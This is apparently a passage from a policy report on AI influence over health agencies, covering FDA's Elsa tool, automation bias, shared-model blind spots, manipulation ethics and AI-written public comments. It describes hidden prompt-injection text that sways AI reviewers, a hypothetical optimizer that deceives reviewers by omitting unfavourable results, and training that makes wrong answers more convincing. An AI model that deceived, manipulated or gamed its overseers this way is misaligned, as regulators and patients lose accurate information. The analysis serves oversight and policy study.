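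His claim holds best for patients who have a diagnosis, a specialist and an insurer that must pay, as American cancer patients often do. *The Crisis in U.S. Cancer Care* (Aaron, 2026) describes how US law makes coverage of cancer drugs automatic, although new chemotherapies extend life by only about two months on average. COVID vaccines also reached billions of people quickly because governments bought them and went looking for people to vaccinate. Hepatitis C drugs work far better than most cancer drugs, yet a smaller share of the people who need them get them, so how well a drug works doesn't seem to decide whether people receive it.

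Amodei partly concedes this later in the same essay, writing that developing a cure is different from eradicating a disease, and that he is less confident AI can solve problems of poverty than problems of science. His general claim is reasonable for a wealthy, insured patient but fails for a prisoner with hepatitis C or for most people at risk of HIV.

### What influence would add

Suppose a medical optimizer wants to cure as many Americans of hepatitis C as possible. It could use computing power and laboratories to develop a drug that cures 100 percent of patients instead of 95, which would cure about 3,400 more of the 68,523 people treated each year. If it instead helped raise the number of treatment courses to 260,000 a year, existing drugs would cure about 182,000 more people annually. Influence over budgets, prices and clinics could therefore lead to more than 50 times as many additional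 cures as the better drug.

An AI asked only to discover a cure for hepatitis C would have no reason to seek influence, because scientists achieved that goal in 2013. Its designers could have shut it down that year without setting back its goal. An AI scored on Gilead's revenue would have reason to seek influence over payers, but it would use that influence to keep prices high.

Curing more people of one disease can also harm people with another. If a state Medicaid programme has $2.2 million left to spend and pays $20,000 for a course of hepatitis C drugs, it can buy Casgevy for one person with sickle cell disease or cure about 105 people of hepatitis C. An optimizer that counted cures would never treat anyone with sickle cell disease while cheaper cures remained. Many people would think that unfair to patients, most of them Black, whose disease American medicine neglected for decades.

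The losses from funding a new drug are usually harder to see than the gains. Karl Claxton and colleagues (2015) estimated that the English health service gained one year of healthy life for about every £13,000 it spent. If it pays £30,000 for a new drug that provides one such year, other patients lose about 2.3 healthy years. Nobody knows who those patients are, so they can't organise a protest. An optimizer devoted to one disease could campaign honestly for such a drug, win, and leave the country less healthy. A payer that refuses to fund the drug may be accounting for patients whom the optimizer ignores.

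Lower prices avoid some of this conflict by leaving more money for everyone else, but they can also discourage companies from developing new drugs. Fixed-fee deals like Australia's are attractive partly because they can protect a company's revenue while allowing many more people to be treated.

Companies, payers and legislatures control prices and coverage, while clinics and prisons control who gets tested and treated. For hepatitis C and HIV, money and open influence over these institutions would help far more patients than better drugs would, though faster tests would help clinics treat people before losing contact with them. For sickle cell disease, a better treatment may matter more. If laboratories could develop a gene therapy that worked as a single injection, without chemotherapy or cells prepared separately for each patient, it would probably reach more people than any new way of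 paying for Casgevy.

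## What do AI systems do inside health agencies, and could they become a route of influence?

Officials who approve drugs or decide coverage work mostly from documents, and AI systems now read some of these for them. An application to the FDA sometimes exceeds 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*. At two minutes a page, one reviewer would need about eight working years to read it, so reviewers have always relied on summaries by sponsors and colleagues. If an AI system writes the summary, it affects what the reviewer notices. A medical optimizer could gain influence that way without lobbying anyone, and an ordinary tool with no goal could shift decisions through its mistakes.

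### How Elsa reached the FDA's files

Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice that the FDA's main AI tool, Elsa, grew out of a program the agency's drug centre had built for its own staff. In May 2025, the agency finished a pilot of such tools with some of its scientific reviewers. The FDA quoted one official as saying tasks that once took three days now took minutes. Makary, then the commissioner, wanted AI in use across the agency by the end of June, and Elsa arrived early that month.

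Elsa runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The FDA said at the launch that staff could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, review trial plans and pick out factories to inspect. Makary and Prasad published a more ambitious plan that month for AI to make a "first-pass" over the documents in an application.

In July, CNN interviewed six current and former FDA employees about Elsa. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, some found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said it cited studies that don't exist and misrepresented real research. One warned that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". CNN Newsource's *Your Health Today* (2025) reports that Elsa couldn't open many of the documents reviewers needed, and that Makary said nobody had to use it. The FDA's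 head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate" like other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. We can't tell from a handful of anonymous accounts how often Elsa made these errors, and language models have improved a great deal since.

In December 2025, the FDA gave all its staff access to AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It listed pre-market reviews, checking reviews, and inspections among the possible uses. It said agents were optional and that more than 70 percent of staff had used Elsa. It also told the news site STAT that agents would not make regulatory decisions or replace human judgment, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*.

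The FDA then had to replace the model underlying Elsa, which had run mainly on Anthropic's Claude. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic and the Defense Department failed to agree on how the military could use it. Within days, the health department cut off its employees' direct access, and a notice on an internal FDA website announced that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's main model, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. On 26 March, a federal court in California paused the president's order, and the GSA, the government's purchasing agency, made Anthropic's models available again. The FDA seems to have stayed with Gemini anyway. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes the switch as done by late May.

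The FDA released Elsa 4.0 on 6 May, along with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 separate collections of applications and other submissions. Until then, staff had to upload each document they wanted Elsa to read. The agency has begun connecting the two systems so that staff can query its files directly. They can also use Elsa to draft documents, analyse numbers, search the web and build their own agents. Walsh expected Elsa to become the main way to access the FDA's data.

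Makary left six days later. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had been running the FDA's food centre, took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026). By July, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had also left, and Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency. In September, the health department appointed Jared Seehafer as the FDA's first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to Reuters' *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (2026).

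Since 16 November, the FDA has called AI "super intelligence" in its new public documents. An executive order requires the new name, which covers the same systems as the legal term "artificial intelligence." The FDA says the change creates no new requirements for sponsors. The change also doesn't affect what Elsa can do.

### Has Elsa made reviews faster or better?

The FDA doesn't appear to have published any measurement of Elsa's effect on the speed or accuracy of drug reviews. The remark that tasks which took three days now take minutes came from one official, who didn't name the tasks. King & Spalding's *FDA Announces Completion of AI-Assisted Scientific Review Pilot* points out that the agency didn't say how many products the pilot covered or what would have counted as success.

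The published figures concern office work. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an official's statement that AI lets the agency handle public-records requests 85 percent more efficiently. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) gives an accuracy of 98 percent for blacking out confidential information. Neither account explains how the agency measured these results. The health secretary told Congress in April that more than 90 percent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, but that figure only shows how widely the tools are used.

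At the conference Turow attended, FDA officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance documents, earlier submissions and the agency's own records. If AI halved that work, it would free about a quarter of their time. Approvals might not come sooner, because reviewers tend to use all the time their deadlines allow, but reviewers could spend the extra hours checking the sponsor's data. They could also be given more applications each.

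The agency could find out by randomly assigning some applications to teams without Elsa and comparing how many errors each group caught. Mass General Brigham tested its AI tool for finding trial patients in much the same way.

### Who signs the decision

Health agencies differ in what they let AI do, but people still make nearly all the final decisions.

| Agency | What AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
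| FDA | Searches and summarises submissions, drafts documents, carries out multi-step tasks | FDA officials |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national agencies | Searches past advice and applications, processes documents, answers regulatory questions | An EMA committee gives an opinion, and the European Commission grants the licence |
| Britain's medicines regulator (MHRA) | Helps assessors check trial applications, processes reports of side effects | MHRA assessors, along with an ethics committee for trials |
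| China's drug regulator (NMPA) | Planned uses include checking applications for missing documents and assisting reviewers | The NMPA, after its drug evaluation centre has reviewed the application |
| US Medicare pilot | Helps judge whether a requested treatment meets coverage rules | A licensed clinician must make any refusal |

European regulators have mostly used AI to find information. Their search tool, Scientific Explorer, initially covered EMA's advice to companies and now also covers applications for new medicines. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI to drug makers, reports that the tool has accuracy scores of 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 means that a search finds everything relevant and nothing else. These scores don't measure whether the tool helps assessors make better decisions.

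Sweden's regulator has gone further with REGULUS, a tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions. By IntuitionLabs' count, 22 medicines authorities in 20 countries now share it. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) acknowledges gaps in research on how to validate and audit AI tools for regulatory assessment. European regulators normally rely on each other to catch mistakes, but a mistake in a shared tool could mislead several of them at once.

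The MHRA bought an AI tool in 2020 to process the many side-effect reports it expected from COVID vaccines. It has since given its assessors tools for checking trial applications. In late 2025, the British government reported that the average time to approve a trial had fallen from 91 days to 41. It credited both AI and wider reforms, so we can't tell from these figures how much AI contributed.

In 2024, the NMPA published a list of 15 uses of AI that it wanted China's drug regulators to develop. Some, such as helping reviewers assess applications, would affect the core of the review. But the list describes goals, so it is a poor guide to how much reviewers use AI now.

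The Medicare pilot, called WISeR, comes closest to giving AI a role in the decision itself. It started in six states in January 2026 and covers treatments that Medicare thinks doctors overuse, such as some nerve-stimulator implants and knee operations for arthritis. Before a doctor provides one of these treatments, technology companies use AI to help judge whether it meets Medicare's rules. Medicare pays these companies a share of what it saves when they prevent unnecessary treatment, so they can earn more by recommending more refusals.

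Requiring a clinician for refusals makes sense if the main danger is that patients go without care. If a drug regulator copied this rule, mistaken approvals could go through without a clinician's involvement.

FDA officials described their approach as "human in the lead" and said AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule out letting it do so in future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

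### When reviewers trust the summary

A signature offers little protection if the person signing trusts the software too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that doctors were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision when the software gave wrong advice than when it gave none.

Experience seems to protect people only partly from following wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right category 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

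Drug reviewers work in teams over months, so they have more chances to notice a mistake than a radiologist looking at one image, but the radiologist can see the whole image. Elsa searches a set of documents for relevant passages, then has the language model write an answer from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This reduces invented references because the model has real text to draw on. But if the search misses a report of liver damage, the summary will leave it out, and the reviewer may have no reason to look for it. An invented reference is easier to catch because anyone who looks it up will find that it doesn't exist.

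AI summaries can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) examined nearly 5,000 summaries of scientific papers by ten language models. In a comparison with summaries by human experts, the AI versions had almost five times the odds of stating a finding too broadly. A model might turn "slowed decline in patients with early disease" into "slows Alzheimer's disease", and a hurried reviewer might accept a label that covers patients the trial excluded.

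Steven Musser, who directs food research at the FDA, said at the conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without assessing whether the three were the better studies. Answers can also change when someone asks the same question again.

A slight bias in an AI tool's summaries would matter most in close cases. Suppose an agency has 22 borderline applications, the number in the research that Schneider described, and optimistic summaries raise each one's chance of approval from 50 to 55 percent. The agency would then approve about one extra drug. No one could find the cause by looking at a single application, because every decision would still look reasonable. Human reviewers have biases too, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas a tool that everyone uses pushes all the reviewers in the same direction.

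Employers can make staff defer to software even when they distrust it. STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm didn't make coverage decisions. FDA staff have no such target, but the agency is short of people and proud of its fast reviews, so they may have little time to check Elsa's output.

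People may also get worse at checking. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The two groups of patients weren't randomly chosen, so something else may explain part of the drop.

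Athni fears a similar loss of skill at the FDA if reviewers spend less time with the original evidence, though he has no data on it. European regulators have listed the effects of AI on jobs and skills among their research priorities, according to Osborne Clarke. New reviewers may be most at risk, because if they start out with summaries they may never learn where companies tend to put bad news, which experienced reviewers know from reading hundreds of trial reports.

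### The same model on both sides

Companies increasingly use AI to prepare submissions that the FDA's AI tools will process. The EMA found that drug makers are using or exploring generative AI to draft their submissions, and Turow advises companies to run submissions through AI before filing so they can fix whatever the FDA's tools are likely to flag.

This should improve many applications, but the two checks are less useful if both sides use the same model. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 mistakes, and each side's AI misses a tenth of them. If the two systems miss mistakes independently, the sponsor's check leaves 100 and the regulator's leaves about 10. If both sides use one model that always misses the same mistakes, the regulator's check finds nothing new and all 100 remain.

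Using different models would help less than this arithmetic implies. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

A model may also overrate its own writing. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models rated their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured it. The study used older models and summaries of news articles, and nobody seems to have tested whether an application drafted with Gemini gets a more favourable summary from a version of Elsa that runs on Gemini. The FDA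 could easily test this by having several models draft the same section and comparing Elsa's summaries of the drafts.

### Writing for a machine reader

Some writing for AI readers is harmless. Hogan Lovells advises sponsors to make their applications "AI-ready" by using consistent terms, clear cross-references and conclusions that readers can trace back to the data, all of which human reviewers would welcome too.

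Other text is written to change what the AI reports. Language models receive both instructions and documents as text and don't always distinguish between them, so a model can treat wording in a document as an instruction. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. Their authors came from 14 institutions, and at least some suspected that peer reviewers were secretly using AI.

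Experiments suggest such tricks can work. Rui Ye and colleagues (2024) showed that hidden text could substantially raise the scores language models gave scientific papers. They estimated that manipulating 5 percent of reviews could push 12 percent of papers out of the top 30 percent. Developers have since made models more resistant, but haven't solved the problem.

There is no known case of this in a drug application. A sponsor would take a large risk, because the FDA keeps the files and knows who sent them, and deceiving the agency is a crime. Text from elsewhere is harder to police, and Elsa can now search the web, where anyone can publish. Musser's example suggests a way to influence the tool without hidden instructions. If AI counts papers without judging them, someone could make a weak claim look well supported by publishing it many times.

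### What a change of supplier revealed

President Trump's order to stop using Claude was unrelated to medicine, but it replaced the system many drug reviewers relied on. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" to teach reviewers how to use AI. The employee thought Claude was much better than Gemini at analysing complex studies.

Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, say the switch was hard because engineers had tuned Elsa's document search and standard instructions to Claude, so they had to rebuild and retest much of the system. They also warn that if staff used both models during one review, the official record might contain conflicting analyses, which could help a company challenge the decision in court. Chew and Yang advise drug companies and have some interest in stressing the risks, but their account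 of the engineering is plausible. The FDA released Elsa 4.0 just 68 days after the order and doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the two models.

A supplier could also gain influence. Google provides both Elsa's main model and the cloud service that hosts it. Its parent company, Alphabet, owns Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs and will want the FDA to approve them. There is no sign that Google has biased Gemini in Isomorphic's favour, and it would lose a great deal if it were caught doing so. Still, the FDA restricts its employees' ownership of drug company shares so that it doesn't have to rely on their good intentions. A slight bias in a language model towards one company's drugs would be harder to detect than a reviewer's shares in that company.

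The agency could reduce its dependence by keeping two suppliers' models ready for use. It would have to pay for testing both, and reviewers would have to learn the weaknesses of each.

### Influence without a goal, and with one

All the problems described so far can occur even if the AI has no goals of its own. A tool can mislead reviewers because its search missed a page, because a sponsor planted text in a file, or because the same model checked the application twice.

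A medical optimizer inside the agency might leave a weak result out of a summary because it predicted that the reviewer would otherwise reject a drug the optimizer expected to save lives. No public report describes an AI system doing this in a health agency. The evidence about how goal-directed agents behave when someone obstructs them comes from staged tests.

Elsa also seems unlikely to behave this way. A task such as comparing two labels takes it a minute, which is far too short to meet Carlsmith's conditions for going rogue. Agents with longer tasks and access to HALO come closer to meeting those conditions, particularly if the agency one day asks the agents to get safe drugs to patients as quickly as possible.

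The risk seems greater on the sponsor's side, where a company might train an AI to get drugs approved. Such a system could learn to mislead reviewers without planning to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models using rewards based on human approval, then had people with limited time judge the answers. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing, even though the researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on a reading task and 18 points more on a programming task.

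A drug company gets too few decisions from the FDA to train a model on them. But if the FDA's tool runs on a model that anyone can buy, the company could use the same model as a substitute reviewer. Its drafting system could then revise an application thousands of times, keeping the changes that reduced the number of objections in the model's reviews. Some of those changes would fix real faults and others would make faults harder to see, and the company might not know which were which.

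### The safeguards and their limits

The FDA's main safeguard is human checking: it says its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Nobody can verify all of this for a 500,000-page application, and AI would save no time if they did. In practice reviewers have to choose what to check. They will probably check what looks odd, so they may miss an important omission from a summary that reads smoothly.

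Elsa also records the sources behind its answers, so a reviewer can trace a statement back to the original document. This works well for catching invented references and misquotations, but it doesn't show reviewers which relevant documents Elsa overlooked.

The FDA has an automated testing system called REN Bench, which compares a language model's output with the agency's own data. It could catch a drop in quality after a change of model. The FDA doesn't seem to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tests are or how often Elsa fails them.

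Other rules protect companies' secrets. Elsa's models don't train on what sponsors submit, and HALO separates data by centre, so staff reviewing drugs can't freely search vaccine files. But rival cancer drugs usually go to the same centre, so this doesn't keep their files apart. FDA staff aren't allowed to use one company's application to judge another's. Turow warns that they could now combine information from different applications by accident, because the old systems were clumsy to use, which had helped keep applications separate.

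European regulators rely heavily on each user's judgment. EMA's *4 principles for safe and responsible use of LLMs* tells staff to be careful about what they enter, cross-check the output, keep learning, and know where to report problems. The advice is sensible, but automation bias affects even people who know they should cross-check.

Limits on AI use can also loosen without much notice. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency didn't use AI for enforcement or external communications. At the May conference, they acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, according to Turow. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that the FDA still isn't open enough about how its reviewers use AI, and that this would change only if a senior official wanted it to.

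Airport security keeps screeners alert with software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag, and managers see whether the screener notices. The FDA could likewise plant known errors in some of Elsa's summaries, reveal them before anyone made a decision, and record how many the reviewers caught. It could also have a few applications reviewed without AI each year, which would preserve reviewers' skills and provide a comparison. Both measures would use some of the staff time that Elsa is supposed to save.

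## When is an AI agent's advocacy to a health institution legitimate?

A sponsor's AI agent could also argue openly with the FDA, as company lawyers and patient groups do. Regulators expect this, and they would make worse decisions if companies stopped arguing for their drugs. So an agent does nothing wrong merely by trying to change a reviewer's mind.

Advocacy is legitimate when it is open about its source and purpose, gives true reasons, uses recognised channels and leaves the decision with the institution. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. Philosophers disagree about which acts count as manipulation, including some that an AI agent would be likely to perform.

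### What counts as manipulation

Some theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. But a company that exaggerates a drug's benefits gives the reviewer misleading information to reason with, so it doesn't bypass the reviewer's reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. Under their definition, an agent that arranged a summary so that the reader overlooked a death would be manipulating the reader. Nagging and guilt trips wouldn't be manipulation, because the target is usually aware of the pressure.

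Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's version, the manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. An agent could do this using only true sentences, for instance by spending nine pages on a drug's convenience and one paragraph on liver damage.

Philosophers who take this view disagree about whose standard determines whether a reason is bad. Claudia Mills thinks manipulators must know that their reasons are bad, while Jason Hanna thinks it matters whether the reasons really are bad. Suppose an agent has learned only from its sponsor's data and overrates the drug. Mills would call it mistaken, but Hanna might call it manipulative. Hanna's standard is easier to apply to AI agents, since reviewers can check an agent's claims against the data but can't easily find out what it believes.

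Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and his account may be the most worrying for AI agents. An agent trained to win approvals would choose whichever argument was most likely to work. If the reviewer was competent, that would usually be a sound argument, so the agent might behave well for years and then switch to a bad argument the first time it expected one to work better.

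Pressure can also be a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who, without lying or hiding anything, makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is intimidated and gives in. Joel Rudinow (1978) counts pressure as manipulation only if it targets a supposed weakness. On his view, AIDS activists who surrounded the FDA's headquarters pressured the agency without manipulating it, but a campaign aimed at one official's fear of scandal would be manipulative.

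A definition can also be too broad. A father who tells an FDA hearing how his son lost the use of his arms will move the officials, but he also tells them something about the disease that a laboratory test doesn't measure.

Choosing how to present a fact raises a similar problem. Patients are more likely to accept an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. A surgeon has to put it one way or the other, but the encyclopedia rejects the conclusion some people draw from this, that choosing the more persuasive wording is harmless. It compares the surgeon to a passenger on a crowded train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door.

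### Five questions for an agent

These accounts suggest a working test, even though philosophers haven't agreed on a definition:

1. Does the agent disclose whom it works for?
2. Are its claims true and complete?
3. Can rivals and critics use the same channel?
4. Can the institution refuse without reprisal?
5. Did an accountable person authorise what the agent did?

The questions about disclosure and truth guard against trickery and hidden influence, and the one about reprisal guards against pressure. Rivals matter because an institution that hears only one side may decide badly even if nobody has deceived it. Authorisation matters because no court can fine or imprison software. "Complete" means including anything likely to change the reader's mind, since it can't mean everything in a 500,000-page application.

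The table applies the test to five things an agent might do for a sponsor.

| Act | Source disclosed? | True and complete? | Open to rivals? | Free to refuse? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a citizen petition under the company's name | Yes | Yes, if it includes unfavourable data | Yes | Yes | Yes, a person signs it |
| Filing thousands of differently worded comments | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
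| Leaving an unfavourable trial out of a briefing | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes | Unclear |
| Tailoring messages to one official's fears | Yes | Possibly | No | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Organising real patients without naming the funder | No | Not complete | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

Authorisation is often unclear because a manager who tells an agent to get a drug approved has authorised the goal but may never learn about the methods.

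A citizen petition is a formal request that the FDA take some action, such as changing a rule. Anyone can file one, and rivals can respond in the public file. The signer must certify that it includes the unfavourable information the petitioner knows about. A petition can meet these requirements and still be bad for patients. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti (2016) studied petitions that could delay cheaper copies of drugs and found that the FDA had denied 92 percent of those it decided between 2011 and 2015. An AI agent could draft many more such petitions at little cost.

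The thousands of comments might contain only true arguments, but together they would give a false impression of how many people agreed. If the agent signed them all with the company's name, it would deceive nobody, and the company would gain little by sending more than one.

People often leave out unfavourable trials too. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the versions published in journals. The FDA had judged 51 percent of the trials positive, but 94 percent of the published ones looked positive, because most of the others were either unpublished or published with a favourable slant.

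Tailoring a message to its recipient is the hardest case to judge. Nobody objects when an advocate gives a safety reviewer the safety data. But suppose an agent learns that an official still fears press coverage after an earlier scandal, and writes to her privately about the headlines she will face if patients die waiting. The agent has named its employer and may have said nothing false. The message is objectionable on Rudinow's account because it plays on a weakness. It fails the test mainly because it is private, so it would also be useful to ask whether the agent would show the official the notes it worked from.

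When patients testify, listeners need to know who paid, because the funder chooses who speaks. If 200 people took a drug and 30 got better, a company could fly 20 of the 30 to a hearing, and all 20 would be telling the truth. At FDA advisory meetings, the chair asks public speakers to disclose financial ties to the sponsor, but they may decline and still speak.

### Comments that nobody wrote

Health officials have already received AI-written comments. In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the federal agency received. Volunteers who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew his comments.

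Large-scale fraud doesn't require modern AI. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal debate about internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student produced 7.7 million.

In the best-known recent case, Southern California's air regulator was considering fees on gas furnaces and water heaters in June 2025. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The regulator usually gets only a handful of comments on a proposal. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that this time more than 20,000 opposing messages arrived through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The regulator's board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

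The headline goes further than the evidence. According to Planning Magazine, the regulator contacted about 175 of the apparent senders, and three of the five who replied said they hadn't sent a message. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of apparent senders who would disown their messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The regulator never established that AI wrote the comments, and CiviClick denies using AI to fabricate messages or sending any without consent. The board also faced pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue.

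The consultant who ran the campaign wouldn't say who had paid for it. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the region's gas company. State and local politicians asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules, so it has an interest in discrediting the opposition. But an opinion article on ArcaMax describes similar complaints from ten San Francisco Bay Area residents, who disowned emails sent in their names to another air regulator.

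### What the law covers

American lobbying law assumes that lobbyists are human. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid to contact officials more than once and spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. A company needs to register only if it employs such a person, so one that used only software for these contacts might, on a literal reading, not have to register. Most of what an agent would do for a drug sponsor falls outside the act anyway, because the act covers contacts with senior and political officials, not ordinary FDA reviewers, and exempts public comments and petitions. It also doesn't require companies to report what they spend on getting the public to write to officials.

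When a federal agency proposes a rule, it must let "interested persons" comment and must consider the relevant points they make. The agency can follow one good argument even if a million form letters oppose it, because comments aren't counted as votes. The law's definition of a person includes individuals and organisations but doesn't mention AI. In practice, a company can file a comment that its AI agent drafted, and officials will treat it as the company's.

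Sponsors request meetings with FDA reviewers under published procedures, and a project manager serves as their main contact with the review team. During a formal hearing, FDA rules bar private discussion of the case with the officials who will decide it. These limits apply to a sponsor whether a person or a program writes its emails, though none seems to have been written with autonomous agents in mind.

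The rules against deceit are stronger but have a gap. It is a federal crime to knowingly and wilfully mislead an agency about an important fact. If an AI agent left a trial with unfavorable results out of a briefing and no employee noticed, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone who knew. The gap matters less for the drug application itself, because FDA regulations require the sponsor to include all relevant data on safety and effectiveness.

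California went further in September 2026, when it enacted SB 1159, which passed with no votes against it in either house, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems and autonomous agents don't count as "persons" or "members of the public" in the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a human has contacted a government agency.

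The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarizes the rule that public comments at local meetings must come from real people. People may still use AI to help them take part, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. That exception mentions only natural persons, but companies still count as persons under several of these laws, so it isn't clear how much a company's agent may file in its name.

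The law may have little effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out that no government agency treated AI as a person before the law passed. The committee also records objections from two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition. They fear that officials will have to guess which comments come from AI, and that an agency could dismiss an inconvenient request by calling its author a bot. Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias, so checking their identities would intrude on their privacy.

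An older California law against deceptive bots applies only to bots that try to sell something or influence an election, so it doesn't fill the gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* shows that an earlier version of the bill also covered the state's Political Reform Act, which regulates lobbyists. The final version leaves that act out. A state law also can't change how the FDA takes comments.

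### The developers' own rules

An agent's conduct also depends on the company that trained its model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them. This check would catch the message about headlines. These rules mainly cover what Claude asserts for itself. Anthropic doesn't consider it lying if Claude writes a one-sided essay at a sponsor's request, but Claude still has to judge whether the essay would do harm.

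The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more explicit about scale. The company promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". This wording would cover both tailored messages and mass comments. An earlier version also had a rule against targeted manipulation of political views, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

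Anthropic and OpenAI take different approaches to power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly, which is close to the five-part test. OpenAI relies more on limiting its models to the goals people give them, and forbids them to gather money, computing power or access for their own purposes. If a sponsor told an agent to win over the FDA's leadership, OpenAI's rule against private goals wouldn't stop it, because the goal would be the sponsor's, though its rule against manipulation might. Claude would have to decide whether the plan was legitimate, which gives it more scope to refuse but also to misjudge.

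Neither document gives a regulator anything to enforce. Anthropic admits that Claude may not always behave as the company intends. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that calling a company's document a constitution risks obscuring where power and accountability lie. Companies can also change their priorities. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its safety framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It planned to rely instead on monitoring and on terms of service that restrict the use of its models for lobbying. A sponsor whose agent lobbied openly and honestly might therefore pass all five questions and still break OpenAI's terms.

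### An interested party that signs its name

In the 2026 policy paper that called clinical trials the main bottleneck, OpenAI also asks governments to make medical data easier for AI to use, give universities and national laboratories lasting access to advanced AI, speed up permits for large computing sites, expand trial capacity and train workers. Several of these changes would help OpenAI's business.

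The paper does well on most of the test. It carries OpenAI's name, anyone can publish a reply, and governments can ignore it. It also includes some facts and requests that don't help the company. It states that by mid-2025 no drug discovered or designed by AI had got through phase III, and it calls for strong limits on training models with sensitive health data.

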